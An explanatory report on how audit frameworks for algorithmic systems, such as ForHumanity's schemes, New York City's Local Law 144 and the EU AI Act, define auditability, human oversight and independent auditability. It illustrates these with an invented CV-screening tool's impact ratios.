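# Auditability, Overseeability and Independent Auditability in Audit Frameworks for Algorithmic Systems

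## Audits of algorithmic systems and the properties they presuppose

An algorithmic system is software that processes data automatically to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or decision. Employers use such systems to sort job applications, banks to screen for fraud, and online platforms to choose what their users see. An audit assesses a system against stated expectations and is carried out by someone separate from the people who built it. The idea comes from finance, where a British law of 1844 required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Auditors of algorithms have adopted much of financial audit's vocabulary but not its settled rules. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by four British regulators, described a field with no specific rules outside closely regulated sectors such as health and aviation, and no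 check on the quality of auditors entering it.

Audit frameworks are meant to supply such rules. A framework lists the requirements an auditor should check, often under headings such as ethics, bias, privacy and cybersecurity. Many frameworks also require that an auditor can examine the system at all (auditability), that people can control it while it runs (overseeability), and that an outsider can examine it (independent auditability). Without these properties, the rest of a framework is hard to apply.

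### What makes an assessment an audit

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) surveys 341 academic audit studies and the work of journalists, law firms, regulators and consultants. It defines an audit as an "independent assessment of an identified audit target" against stated expectations, with the explicit or implicit aim of accountability.

Each part of the definition narrows what counts as an audit. The independence requirement is fairly weak, since assessors must be operationally distinct from the team that engineered the system but may work for the same company. The target must be a specific system that exists outside the study, so a model trained only for the study does not count. Auditors can sometimes examine a stand-in for the target, as in one audit of Proctorio, a product for supervising online exams, which examined the product's underlying open-source code. The expectations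 can be as loose as a set of principles or as exact as a numerical threshold, but someone must hold them for that particular system. The accountability clause excludes much academic work that measures fairness in the abstract without using the results to judge a particular product.

An audit intended to bring about accountability does not guarantee it. Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior* that an audit only produces information, which other people then have to understand and use. Birhane and colleagues found that only some of the audits they reviewed led to the changes the auditors wanted.

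The auditee is the organisation whose system or practices the auditor examines. A criterion is a requirement against which the auditor reaches a verdict, and evidence is what the auditor bases the verdict on, such as log entries, documents, interviews or test results. The target of evaluation is the system, components and data flows that a given audit covers. If the target includes only a model, the auditor learns nothing about the office routine around it, but the regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum stress that they care about the whole process behind a decision, including any human review before the decision becomes final.

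### An example: the CV-screening tool

Take an invented case. An employer uses a CV-screening tool that receives 2,000 applications a month. The tool shortlists 528 people and rejects 1,472.

| | Applicants | Shortlisted | Rejected | Share shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,200 | 360 | 840 | 30% |
| Women | 800 | 168 | 632 | 21% |
| All | 2,000 | 528 | 1,472 | 26.4% |

The employer requires a recruiter to review each rejection before it goes out, about 70 reviews every working day. The company that developed the tool is its provider, and the employer that uses it is its deployer.

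Birhane and colleagues describe four stages that audits tend to follow, though not every audit has all of them. Suppose several women complain that a hiring tool rejected them. In the harms discovery stage, the auditor chooses the tool as the target and sex discrimination as the possible harm. The auditor then chooses a standard, such as the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment practice under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. In the analysis stage, the auditor compares the rates. If the tool selects 21% of women and 30% of men, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, so the tool falls short of the standard. Finally, the auditor communicates the result to the employer, a regulator or the public.

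This one-line calculation was possible only because someone had recorded each applicant's sex and the tool's decision, and had kept the records.

### Who audits, and what they examine

Birhane and colleagues call an auditor internal if it has a contractual relationship with the auditee and external if it does not. This differs from ordinary usage, since a consultancy that an employer hires to satisfy a legal mandate counts as internal. So do the "independent auditors" of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms.

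*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), classifies the same people differently. A first-party audit is an organisation's audit of itself. A second-party audit is, for example, a customer's audit of a supplier. Third-party audits include certification audits and those required by statute. The same consultancy doing the same job can therefore be "internal" in one text and "third party" in another, so the word "independent" in a framework is of little use until the reader knows which relationship it excludes.

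The contract affects auditors' incentives and their access to information. The auditee often selects and pays auditors who have a contract. Auditors without one choose their own targets, usually on behalf of the people a system affects, but Birhane and colleagues note that they typically struggle to get the information they need and can face retaliation from the company after they publish.

Audits also differ in what the auditor looks at, and here the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum distinguishes governance, empirical and technical audits.

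A governance audit checks whether the organisation has suitable policies and has followed them. For the CV tool, the auditor would read the rule about reviewing rejections, the instructions to recruiters and any impact assessment. These documents can show that the rule exists, but it is harder to tell whether recruiters scrutinise the rejections or click through them. The forum warns that judging this may require further data and some knowledge of the setting.

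An empirical audit measures a system's effects from its inputs and outputs. The auditor could compare the shortlisting rates in the table, or submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the apparent sex of the applicant. Journalists often work this way because they can do it without the company's help. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal set up 100 automated accounts to watch TikTok videos and see what the app recommended. However, this method can expose a problem without explaining it or pointing to a remedy.

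An auditor usually needs a technical audit to explain a system's behaviour, which means inspecting the source code, the training data or the objective the developers set for the model. The auditor might find that the CV tool marks applicants down for gaps in employment, which more of the women have. Technical audits are slow and expensive, and they require access that regulators can sometimes compel but academics usually cannot. Diakopoulos treats the ability to submit inputs and observe outputs as the minimum for any audit of a model, and adds that an auditor may need access from more than one company, since a deployer's application may run on another developer's model.

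Whatever the method, an audit finding generally describes a system at one moment, whether the auditor examines it before or after release. Some providers retrain their models every week or even every day, and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum cautions that earlier measurements may no longer hold after retraining. If an auditor clears the CV tool in March and the provider retrains it in April, the employer is relying on an audit of the earlier model.

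### Properties that an audit checks and properties that make checking possible

An audit checks whether a tool meets the criteria the auditor has set for properties such as fairness, privacy and security. Auditability, overseeability and independent auditability determine whether anyone can carry out that check, or correct a mistake in time to help the person it affects.

A system can have either kind of property without the other. A tool might shortlist men and women at the same rate, but nobody could show this if the employer deleted every application and decision the following day. The tool in the example fails the four-fifths test, and complete records make it easy to audit on that point.

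*Auditability* is the extent to which a system and its records let an auditor reach a justified verdict on stated criteria, although rival definitions exist. For example, an auditor may need to establish from an employer's records whether a recruiter reviewed each of 1,472 rejections before it was sent.

*Overseeability* is the extent to which a system lets people understand, override and stop it while it is in use. A hiring tool, for example, is more overseeable if a recruiter can see why it rejected an applicant, reverse the decision and halt the tool if a whole batch looks wrong. The word is rare. Most texts, including Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, refer instead to systems that people can effectively oversee.

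*Independent auditability* is the extent to which an auditor whom the auditee does not control can reach a verdict from evidence the auditee could not have altered unnoticed. It depends, for example, on whether an outside auditor can tell if someone edited an employer's log of completed reviews before handing it over.

Overseeability differs from auditability in its timing. An audit in June may find that qualified women lost interviews in March, but by then the employer has probably filled the posts. A recruiter with the time and the means to overrule the tool in March could have put those women back on the shortlist. Independent auditability also requires that outsiders can trust the log. The employer's own compliance department might find the log adequate because it knows who keeps it and how. An outsider does not know this and needs some other reason to believe that the log is genuine.

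The distinction is between the roles that properties play in an audit, and these roles can overlap. A framework can make auditability itself a criterion, for example by requiring the employer to keep logs, and the auditor then checks for logs as for anything else. Security plays both roles, since an intruder who can rewrite the log also makes the evidence about fairness unreliable. The difference still matters in practice, because a failed privacy criterion gives the auditor one bad finding to report, whereas unreliable records cast doubt on every finding that rests on them, including the favourable ones.

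### Who writes the frameworks, and what force they have

The same requirement can be binding or only advisory for an employer, depending on who wrote it. Legislators write binding requirements, such as New York City's Local Law 144, which mandates annual audits of AI hiring tools.

Regulators mostly write guidance on existing laws. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, has an AI auditing framework that combines tools for its own investigators with guidance and a toolkit for organisations. Using the toolkit is voluntary, but the office can inspect an organisation's premises and interview its staff under data protection law. These powers give organisations a reason to take its guidance seriously.

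Standards bodies such as ISO publish technical standards. Compliance with these is also normally voluntary, but a law can attach legal benefits to it. Under the AI Act, a provider that conforms to a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies have drawn up at the European Commission's request and that the Union has published in its Official Journal.

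Academic researchers and non-profits such as ForHumanity also write frameworks. These have no legal force of their own, but an organisation may adopt one because its customers want it, as food companies do with Fairtrade certification, or because a contract requires it.

Agreement on a framework matters even where no law is involved. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum argues that an audit without commonly agreed standards can provide only advice, not assurance. Without such standards, an employer could choose whichever criterion its tool passes.

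### When the AI Act's high-risk duties apply

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, places extensive duties on providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. The CV tool is one of these, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. The tool remains high-risk even if a recruiter reviews the rejections. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's reading of the Commission's draft guidelines, reports that human involvement alone does not change the classification. The Commission also discusses a similar system that ranks candidates for employment agency caseworkers to review, which counts as high-risk because its rankings directly affect which candidates the agency refers to employers.

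The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III of the Act, a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I.

The delay arose mainly because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their supervising authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, and the others were still in development.

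Even after December 2027, the Act will not routinely require an outside audit of the CV tool, because under the rules in the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of recruitment systems assess their own conformity. The Commission has the power to change this later. A self-assessment counts as an audit in Birhane and colleagues' sense only if the provider gives the job to people who did not build the tool.

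The European Union applies the high-risk requirements to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A provider that starts selling the CV tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design can keep selling it to private employers without meeting those requirements. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

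## How frameworks turn ethics, bias, privacy and cybersecurity into audit criteria

Before an auditor can check whether a CV-screening tool is fair, someone has to decide what counts as fair and what evidence is needed to judge it. ForHumanity, a non-profit founded in 2016, has tried to do this for almost every kind of automated system. The web page for its programme, *Independent Audit of AI Systems*, lists five areas in which these systems affect people: ethics, bias, privacy, trust and cybersecurity. An organisation either meets each of ForHumanity's criteria or does not, and auditors may not certify partial compliance.

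ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) proposes modelling AI audits on financial audits, in which independent auditors apply uniform rules. It attributes public confidence in company accounts to this arrangement.

The programme consists of many certification schemes, each with its own criteria. ForHumanity's *Projects* lists the current schemes, including several for data protection laws and others for cybersecurity, ethics committees and hiring tools. Bias has no scheme of its own, but criteria on it are included in other schemes. Trust also has no separate scheme, and seems to be what ForHumanity hopes the whole arrangement will produce, since it calls that arrangement an "infrastructure of trust".

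An employer with a CV-screening tool would start from ForHumanity's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT) Use Case Definitions* (2026), a draft that sorts hiring and personnel software by what it does. CV scoring falls under recruiting and hiring. The employer must meet the criteria for that use and can ignore those for, say, staff surveillance. It also needs certification under either the EU AI Act scheme or a general governance scheme known as CORE, which ForHumanity's *CORE AAA System Governance* describes as the prerequisite for all the others. ("AAA" is ForHumanity's abbreviation for AI, algorithmic and autonomous.)

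### Fixing the target of evaluation

The employer and the auditor define the target of evaluation in a contract. In the example in ForHumanity's manual, the contract should cover the system's inputs and outputs of personal data, where processing begins and ends, its legal basis, and a diagram of the data flows. If the employer leaves out a neighbouring system that appears in the diagram, it has to justify the boundary in writing. The description also must not mislead the people whose data the system processes.

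Under ForHumanity's *NYC Bias Audit*, a scheme drafted for New York City's law on hiring tools, the employer being audited chooses which systems to submit, and the auditor examines only what the contract covers. An employer might therefore submit a CV tool's scoring model and leave out the recruiters who review its rejections. That omission is harder to defend under the newer definition in ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026), a catalogue of criteria for organisations that buy AI systems. It defines a system as the whole application, including human oversight, so the recruiters' review is part of the CV tool.

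### SHALL, SHOULD and MAY

Each criterion contains one of three verbs, which determine what the organisation must show. ForHumanity's manual treats SHALL as a requirement that the organisation must satisfy to be compliant. SHOULD marks a recommendation. The organisation can follow it or document that it has accepted the risk of not following it and why that risk is tolerable. MAY marks a free choice, and the organisation complies by recording what it chose, with the pros and cons.

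Suppose a scheme had three criteria for the CV tool. The employer SHALL keep a log of the recruiters' reviews, and an employer without a log fails. A second recruiter SHOULD recheck a sample of rejections, but an employer that has never rechecked any still passes if it has written down why it accepts the risk. Recruiters MAY see the tool's score before they read the CV, and the employer passes either way if it documents its choice.

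"Compliant" can therefore mean that an organisation did something or that it explained why it did not. The 2026 procurement guidance keeps SHALL as a requirement, has auditors evaluate SHOULD "in context", and does not explain MAY.

### Who writes the criteria, and who certifies

ForHumanity drafts the criteria with volunteers, who numbered more than 3,200 by 2026. Anyone may join and comment on the drafts. Ideally, a government or regulator then approves the criteria. For a scheme based on British data protection law, that would be Britain's Information Commissioner's Office.

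ForHumanity also trains the auditors, through online courses that end in a supervised exam, but separate certification bodies certify companies. These bodies employ the trained auditors. They need a licence from ForHumanity and, where the jurisdiction provides for it, accreditation from a national authority. A certification body is liable if it wrongly declares a client compliant. Its certificates last twelve months, and it can withdraw one sooner, for instance if the system drifts from its documented purpose.

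ForHumanity's independence rules address conflicts of interest among auditors who also sell other products or services. A certification body may accept a reasonable audit fee from the auditee but no other payment. Consultants may help a company prepare for its audit, but the same firm cannot prepare and audit the same client within twelve months. A rule against collusion prohibits consultants and certification bodies from regularly steering clients to each other "excessively", though the manual gives no figure for what is excessive.

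Some conflicts of interest remain. The employer still pays its auditor, and Birhane and colleagues would call that auditor internal. ForHumanity inspects samples of the certification bodies' working papers, but it also has a financial interest in their business because it collects licence fees when they earn revenue.

### Four criteria and their evidence

In the procurement guidance, ForHumanity pairs almost every criterion with the kind of evidence that satisfies it. These four criteria apply to an employer that is about to buy a CV tool and has set up a team of experts to specify what it needs.

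| Area | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Top management "shall appoint a natural person(s) trained in Algorithm Ethics" to the expert team | Correspondence, internal or external |
| Bias | The team "shall establish metrics, measurements, and thresholds" for judging whether the vendor's bias assessments are sufficient | Internal procedure manual |
| Privacy | The team must assess "whether there is a need for processing Personal Data" and record its conclusion | Internal procedure manual |
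| Cybersecurity | The team "shall require acceptable assurance" that the system meets its legal duties and one of three named security standards | Internal procedure manual |

"Internal procedure manual" is a broad category that also takes in assessments, studies and minutes of meetings.

Each criterion turns its subject into something an auditor can check. For ethics, the auditor needs only a letter of appointment and some proof of training. The cybersecurity criterion relies largely on existing standards, since the vendor can satisfy the buyer with a certificate such as ISO 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security. The vendor can also use ForHumanity's own security scheme, which *Cybersecurity* claims meets all the requirements of ISO and of NIST, the American standards institute. The bias criterion requires the buyer to set a threshold but does not specify what it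 should be.

### What the catalogue requires on auditability and oversight

The same catalogue requires little on auditability. Before inviting bids, the buyer's team must record that it has determined that the system's design, development and deployment "is auditable", a term ForHumanity does not define. "Logging, record-keeping, and auditability" is also on a long list of subjects for which the team decides whether to set minimum specifications, so a team could set none. Buyers must also add a "Right to audit, as applicable" to the contract.

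The definition of an event log is more concrete. Each entry has to identify the user, activity, date and time, device and network address. For the CV tool, such a log would show which recruiter opened a rejection and when, but not whether the recruiter read it.

ForHumanity's catalogue uses the terms "human oversight" and "intervenability", and never "overseeability". Intervenability, a term from an ISO standard, is the extent to which an operator can step in soon enough to prevent harm. The buyer's team must set measures and thresholds for a system that "Can be stopped by authorized human intervention" and "Remains stopped until intentionally restarted by a human", with no way for the system to override either. For human oversight, the team's criteria must cover training, a log of every human interaction with the system, and a process for assessing the well-being of the person overseeing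 it.

### One ratio, two criteria

Bias is the clearest example of how much a criterion's wording matters, because the underlying quantity is simple. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), has auditors compare selection rates as the four-fifths rule does and calls the result the impact ratio. For the women who applied through the CV tool, the ratio is 0.70 (a selection rate of 21% against 30%).

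The employer would meet the criterion "the employer has calculated and published the ratio" by publishing 0.70, but would fail the criterion "the ratio is at least 0.80". To pass the second with the men's rate unchanged, the tool would have had to shortlist 192 women, 24 more than it did. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the shortfall, because the gap between the men's and women's rates is about 4.5 standard errors, and random variation alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 months.

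New York City's criterion requires auditors to measure bias but sets no passing score. Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* requires them to calculate selection rates and impact ratios, and DCWP's *AEDT FAQ* confirms that Local Law 144 requires no specific action based on the results. Laws against discrimination still apply, so an employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.70 complies with the audit law but may give a claimant some evidence. Some companies add their own benchmark. For example, pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, a guide to the audit of a hiring test, says that a ratio below 0.8 indicates potential bias.

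ForHumanity's catalogue lies between the two. It defines "adverse impact" by a fairness threshold that the organisation's own ethics committee sets, and gives 70%, 80% and 90% as examples. The CV tool's ratio of 0.70 is an adverse impact with a threshold of 80% but not with one of 70%, because the ratio has to be below the threshold. The employer's committee can therefore decide the result by choosing the threshold, and it may already know the ratio when it chooses.

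### The criterion audit

New York's law leaves so much open that auditors have had to work out for themselves what a proper audit under it involves. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) offer an answer in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, drawing partly on their own practice. All six authors list an affiliation with BABL AI, a company that carries out such audits, including the pymetrics audit.

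Lam and colleagues call their design a "criterion audit", an independent, external evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a particular law or standard. The system must satisfy all the criteria, and each must be observable enough for an auditor to form an unambiguous opinion. They also want the criteria to be public, the auditors to be trained and accredited in a standard way, and at least part of the results to be published.

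The procedure follows financial audit closely. The auditor first learns how the system works through a questionnaire or interviews. The auditee then submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion. The auditor next checks whether the evidence is true, for example by watching the auditee's staff rerun the bias calculation. A public report gives the verdict on each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion, and a certificate records the result.

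In this version, the auditee tests the system and the auditor judges the quality of the testing. A published audit summary from HackerRank, which sells software for assessing programmers, describes an engagement of this kind. The auditor assessed whether the company's testing methods and controls satisfied the criteria, and whether its statements were free from material misstatement. Lam and colleagues concede that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping, but they argue that the indirect approach costs less when a company has many systems, and that auditors who run the tests themselves lose the distance they need to judge those tests.

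New York's law mentions only the analysis of selection rates. Lam and colleagues' criteria for the law include eight on that analysis, three on governance and three on risk assessment. They argue that an auditor cannot trust the numbers without knowing who in the company answers for them and which risks the company has considered. In their example, a hiring system displays candidates in pages, and recruiters mostly contact the people on page one. An analysis that counted everyone on the list as "selected" would miss the disadvantage of being on page four. The auditor would know to ask for a different measure only if a risk assessment had identified the problem.

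None of the fourteen criteria sets a minimum impact ratio. One requires the auditee to disclose the ratios, and another requires statistical tests of the differences between groups. An employer using the CV tool could meet all fourteen with an impact ratio of 0.70, and the certificate would mean that the employer had measured the disparity competently.

### Scoring how far an audit is possible

ForHumanity and Lam and colleagues both assume that an auditor will have some way to check any clear criterion. In *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues (2022) question that assumption for the more technical properties. Their white paper came out of a workshop organised by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the TÜV association of technical inspection companies and the research institute Fraunhofer HHI.

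Berghoff and colleagues propose a "Certification Readiness Matrix". Its rows are the phases of a system's life, plus the system's place in an organisation and in the physical world. Its columns are seven properties: security, safety, performance, robustness, interpretability, traceability and risk management. Each cell holds a score from 0, where no audit is possible, to 10, where the property is fully auditable at that stage. They filled in an example matrix by scoring the applications presented in the workshop's ten talks and taking the highest score for each cell, so it shows the best that any of these applications could do at the time.

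Traceability and risk management scored highest, and performance did in part, because auditors can adapt methods they already use for ordinary software. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability needed the most progress, and in 2022 the group thought breakthroughs were unlikely in the near future. The scores themselves deserve little weight because Berghoff and colleagues had not yet written scoring rules and, by their own account, relied on intuition. They also left out ethics, bias, privacy and human oversight, although they note that others could add columns for bias and privacy.

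The design is still useful as a check on the other two. A framework can contain the criterion "the CV tool withstands applicants who manipulate their CVs to deceive it", which looks as binary as a criterion about a published ratio. But if nobody has a reliable method for testing it, the auditor will have to pass or fail the tool on something easier to find, such as a document in which the provider describes its defences. That cell of the matrix would have a low score, so readers would know not to rely on the verdict.

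### The dispute over binary criteria

ForHumanity argues that pass-or-fail criteria are clear, make organisations comparable and leave less to the auditor's discretion.

The argument from clarity is partly about incentives. ForHumanity reasons that an auditor who is liable for the report will presume non-compliance when a criterion is ambiguous. That may be right, but an auditor whom the client pays might just as easily resolve the doubt in the client's favour, and ForHumanity offers no evidence either way. Requiring a yes-or-no verdict also does not make the question clear. It is clear what "The employer published the ratio" means, but the procurement guidance also calls for buyers to determine whether a system has been "sufficiently tested", which is ambiguous. Even the numerical criterion is misworded. Its definition of adverse impact compares the threshold with the selection rate, although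 the examples of 70%, 80% and 90% make sense only for the ratio between rates. Read literally, it would find an adverse impact on the men too, since the tool shortlisted only 30% of them.

Organisations certified under ForHumanity's rules are not fully comparable, because the rules allow them to meet different standards. Two employers could use the same CV tool with the same results, and only one would find an adverse impact, because their ethics committees had chosen different thresholds. One might have followed every SHOULD, while the other documented its reasons for following none. A fixed threshold would solve part of this problem but would discard information. With the men's rate at 30%, a tool that shortlisted 191 women would fail, while tools that shortlisted 192 or 240 would both pass. The published ratio is more useful than the verdict for comparing employers. ForHumanity does allow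 some distinction between levels of compliance, since the contract may provide for the auditor to report whether compliance is merely sufficient or "mature".

Binary criteria remove some of the auditor's discretion, because the auditor cannot award a partial score such as 6 out of 10. But the manual still leaves the certification body "sole discretion" to judge whether the evidence is good enough, with non-binding guidance on what usually suffices. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that auditors must use judgment. Their auditors have to decide, for example, whether the analysis should count candidates who get an interview or candidates who get the job. In the CV example, if the recruiters' reviews put 24 rejected women and no men back on the shortlist, the ratio would be 0.70 before review and 0.80 after it, and the verdict would depend on which figure the auditor accepted.

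So binary criteria deliver part of what ForHumanity claims for them, mainly where the criterion concerns a plain fact. Critics object that such facts tend to be about documents, which auditees will produce. The New York rules drew similar complaints before they took effect. In DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools Updated*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, pointed out that the law defined the impact ratio but not the procedures that would make an audit adequate. A submission in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* went further, arguing that fairness is too complex to reduce to a simple ratio.

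Ethics is harder to turn into audit criteria. ForHumanity's *Necessity Assessment BOK* (2026) makes a "necessity assessment" the first step of certification, so that organisations justify having a system before they balance its risks. It is worth asking an employer whether it needs software to reject 1,472 people a month, but an auditor with a binary criterion can establish only that the employer answered in the required way. Two employers could reach opposite conclusions on the same facts and both comply. The requirements for the committee that helps answer the question have a similar problem. ForHumanity's *Ethical Oversight* calls for ethics officers who are trained in algorithm ethics and "Committed to diversity in thought". An auditor can inspect a training certificate, but it is not obvious what would count as evidence of the commitment.

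ForHumanity's manual requires more than paperwork. It states that "High-level policies are not sufficient to demonstrate implementation". Procedures must be detailed, current and in operation, and an organisation that identifies a risk must show that it acted on it. Auditors may also use what the manual calls physical testing, which includes examining evidence left by past events, watching staff carry out a task and running technical tests. The certification body can replace the listed evidence with stronger evidence, but not weaker.

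This is a fair answer about what auditors have the power to do, but it is less reassuring about what they will do by default. In the procurement guidance, only two criteria list physical testing as evidence, and both apply after the purchase. Most of the others list the internal procedure manual. Much therefore depends on how ForHumanity words each criterion. An employer whose recruiters click through all 1,472 rejections in an afternoon would still meet the criterion "The employer has a procedure for reviewing rejections." The criterion "A recruiter examined each rejection before it was sent" is also binary, but an auditor could not verify it from a procedure manual.

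On ethics, ForHumanity leaves moral standards to each country's laws and the organisation's own code, and does not claim that its auditors can tell right from wrong. It requires evidence of how the organisation reached its decision, such as minutes of the debate, a record of the trade-offs and a statement of the remaining risk. Organisations must also publish their code of ethics and their ethical risk assessment, because ForHumanity expects critics to read them and object. An applicant rejected by the CV tool could then dispute the employer's reasons for using it, even if the auditor had certified the employer as compliant.

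## What auditability means

An auditor can apply the criterion "A recruiter examined each rejection before it was sent" only if there is some way to find out whether the recruiters did so. Writers on AI audits broadly agree that auditability means that such a way exists, but they disagree about whether it is a property of the system, the organisation around it, a period of its operation, a claim about it, or the auditor's own position. A CV-screening tool can therefore count as auditable on one reading but not on another.

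### Rival definitions

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission before the AI Act, treated auditability as a property of the system. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) quotes the group's 2019 guidelines, in which auditability "enables the assessment of algorithms, data and design processes". The glossary of the group's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) defines it as a system's ability to undergo that assessment. For the CV tool, the assessment covers the scoring model, the CVs that the provider trained it on and the provider's design choices. It does not obviously cover the recruiters, although they decide whether a bad score keeps a candidate from getting an interview.

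Verma and colleagues close this gap by counting organisational processes as well as technical ones. Under their definition, the employer's instructions to recruiters and its records of the recruiters' reviews help make the tool auditable. This fits how hiring works, but it means the provider cannot make the tool auditable alone, because the employer keeps many of the records.

In *AuditMAI*, Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues (2024) define auditability as an auditor's ability "to obtain accurate and relevant auditable artefacts for answering concrete audit questions". An artefact is a piece of evidence, such as a design document or a log from the running system. Their sample questions include who created a model and what measures the developers took against bias. In one of their two industrial projects, software for a federal agency extracted information from environmental permits. The system's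 operators wanted to know its average confidence for each type of information, whereas legal analysts wanted to know whether a particular run had succeeded.

If auditability is relative to questions, the CV tool can be called auditable only for particular questions. An auditor may be able to establish which version of the model scored an application but not how long the recruiter looked at it. Waltersdorfer and colleagues also advise against collecting everything, since only some of it will be relevant. That is sensible, but it means the employer has to guess in advance which questions will come up. An employer that never recorded applicants' sex will have trouble answering a complaint about sex discrimination two years later.

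For AI agents, which take actions such as sending emails with limited supervision, the emphasis shifts to reconstructing what happened. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe auditability as the ability to reconstruct what an agent did, check whether it complied with policy and attribute responsibility. Their formal definition applies to an *execution*, a period of the system's operation, and is relative to a set of policies, a record and minimum scores on five measurable dimensions. The same tool could be auditable in March but not in April if the employer's log server failed in between. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on how high the minimum scores should be, so two auditors could apply the definition correctly to the same month and reach different conclusions.

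Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, shift auditability again, treating it as a property of claims. A claim is auditable when someone has specified the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these things. "A recruiter reviews every rejection" also specifies too little, but the employer could supply the missing details. It could rewrite the claim as "Under version 2 of our review policy, a recruiter confirmed each of March's 1,472 rejections before the email went out", name the review log and the mail server's log as the evidence, and agree that one unreviewed rejection would refute it. Even then, the auditor may be unable to reach a verdict, for instance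 if the employer has lost a week of the log.

This definition is the most exact, and it requires the employer to state its claim precisely. But the easiest way to make a claim auditable is often to narrow it. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a firm states that a person approves every external email. The auditable version covers only emails with attachments and allows a person to approve a batch at once. An employer could narrow its claim in the same way, and readers of a favourable verdict might still think it applied to the original.

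### What ALTAI asks

ALTAI is a self-assessment list, so the organisation that builds or uses the system answers the questions itself. Two questions are under the heading "Auditability". The first is whether the organisation has set up mechanisms that make auditing easier, such as tracing the development process, recording where training data came from, and logging the system's processes, outcomes and effects. The second is "Did you ensure that the AI system can be audited by independent third parties?"

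A later part of the list, on risk management, again covers outsiders, with questions about whether the organisation has planned for external guidance or third-party audits to oversee ethical concerns, and whether those third parties stay involved after development ends.

It is useful to keep the questions apart because the employer in the CV example could answer yes to the one about mechanisms, since it logs every score, and no to the one about independent third parties, since it shows the logs to nobody. The surrounding text separates them less clearly. It envisages evaluation by "internal and external auditors" and calls for the possibility of independent audits in applications that affect fundamental rights, but the glossary defines every audit as an independent examination that provides third-party assurance. If the glossary is right, a system that only insiders can examine is not auditable,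 and the question about third parties is redundant.

Neither auditability question requires evidence for the answer. An employer might answer yes on independent audits because it has signed an access agreement with a regulator, or only because no outsider has ever asked for an audit. ALTAI also allows organisations to keep business models and intellectual property confidential, so an employer can answer yes without publishing anything.

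### Neighbouring terms

Verma and colleagues use "transparency" to mean the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and use. An employer is being transparent if its careers page says that software scores each CV and lists the factors it uses, but an auditor cannot learn from that page whether anyone reviewed the rejections. If an employer instead gave an auditor every record and told the public nothing, the software would be auditable without being transparent to applicants.

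More disclosure does not always help the auditor. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) describes a "transparency paradox" in which too much information, or the wrong kind, makes a process harder to understand. An employer could bury the review log among millions of lines about server maintenance, on purpose or because nobody considered what the auditor needed.

Explainability means making the system's workings understandable to people. For example, the CV tool might show a recruiter that a 14-month gap in employment lowered an applicant's score. This may help the recruiter decide whether to overrule the tool, but it does not reveal that the tool shortlists women less often than men, or that a colleague confirmed 200 rejections in ten minutes. Cobbe and colleagues argue that the fault often lies outside the model, in the purpose it is used for or the assumptions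 behind that use, so explaining the model will not reveal it.

*From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) uses a joint ISO, IEC and IEEE standard's definition of traceability, which is the degree to which someone can link items such as requirements, system elements and tests, especially where one item led to the next. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives a definition closer to an auditor's needs, the ability to reconstruct which artefacts, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. The CV tool is traceable if someone can start from one rejection email and work back to the score, the model version, the training data and the engineer who approved the release.

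An auditor needs such links and a standard to judge them by. The trail might lead to a recruiter who clicked "confirm" after two seconds, and whether that was a review depends on the employer's policy. *From Traceability to Justifiability* makes a similar point about software development, where the traced record doesn't show whether an action was justified. ALTAI treats traceability as a means to auditability, which seems right.

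Reviewability is the hardest of the four to separate from auditability. Cobbe and colleagues took the idea from English administrative law, where courts generally ask whether a public body reached its decision properly rather than whether the decision was right. They group the stages of a process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and a reviewable process has records from every stage. The records should be accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to the people owed an account.

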